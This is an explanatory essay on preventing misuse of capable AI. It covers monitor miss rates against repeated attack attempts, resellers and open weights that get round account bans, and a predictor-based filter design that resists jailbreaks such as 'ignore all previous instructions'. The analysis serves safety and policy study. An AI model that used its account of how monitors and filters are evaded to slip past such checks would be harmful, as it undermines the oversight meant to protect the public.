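Restricted access also makes automated monitors more useful, though a malicious user, unlike a goal-agnostic model, will try to get past them. If the monitors together missed one dangerous output in 8,000, an attacker who made 8,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past them. The company can prevent this by banning the attacker after the first few alarms, but only if the attacker can't easily return under another name.

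That condition often fails. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre linked the low cost of these attacks to widely available hacking software, combined with either capable open models or illegal resellers of API access. A reseller can hide the real customer from the AI company, and someone running an open model doesn't need an account.

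The security expert Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Restrictions could still stop less skilled users and make attacks slower or more expensive. They also depend on the company being trustworthy, because an API does not prevent its owner from misusing the model behind it.

### Limiting the release of weights

Keeping the weights private protects the company's other safeguards, since anyone with a copy of the weights can remove those safeguards. Once the weights are published, the company can't withdraw them the way it can close an abusive account, because people can keep the copies they have already downloaded.

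When one company withholds its weights, it delays misuse only until somebody else releases an equally capable model. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. If an open model matched GPT-6.2 Astra after six months, anyone with enough computing power could run an attacker just as capable by about May 2027. The institute warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will keep up with the large jumps of 2026, so the delay may be longer.

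To make the limit last, governments would have to impose it on every developer able to build such a model, including those in rival countries, and the developers would have to protect their weights from theft. porby feared that even one or two years would be too short for society to change course, and expected some serious but not catastrophic harm as a result.

### Using a predictor as a filter

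In LawZero's design, the software around the predictor, rather than the predictor itself, refuses requests. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. If the predictor also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the harms on its designers' list, the software withholds the answer.

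This avoids the conflict between refusal and goal agnosticism, because the deployed system refuses while the predictor inside it has no preference about toxins. The system may also be harder to jailbreak, because the predictor treats a command to ignore all previous instructions only as evidence that somebody wrote it. LawZero says this needs more study.

The filter could also monitor other AI systems, and LawZero plans to have it examine their past actions as well as their current ones. It might then recognise a campaign divided into innocent-looking tasks, if it received enough of the history.

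The filter's protection depends on who runs the software. Someone who had the predictor without the filter would get the answer of 55%. The designers also choose which harms to list and how much risk to allow, so a government that wanted to spy on its critics could leave spying off the list. Even honest designers would struggle with requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A poison-control centre might have a good reason to ask about the toxin, but the filter would have to detect whether the request came from one.

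### Does preventing misuse require a powerful optimiser?

One reader of the *FAQ* thought these difficulties undermined the case for goal agnosticism. The reader argued that if nobody can keep powerful systems away from malicious people forever, someone may have to build a maximiser strong enough to stop the misuse. People would then have to give it exactly the right goal, which is the problem goal agnosticism was supposed to avoid.

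porby agreed that preventing misuse would probably take something strong, but not a maximiser with a narrow target. A system close to the intuitive idea of corrigibility might be enough, and porby expected people to have one before dangerous optimisers became common. This depends on careful developers staying ahead for long enough to make use of their lead, and the short gap between private and open models makes that harder.

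Stronger defences would help even where nobody can control the attacker's model. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers are also valuable to defenders, and its team used Claude to analyse the evidence from the spying campaign. According to Martin, the National Cyber Security Centre found that the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, so basic security measures could still stop many of them. Such measures may not be enough against the strongest models, since Zero Energy already followed many recommended practices when GPT-6.2 Astra broke in.
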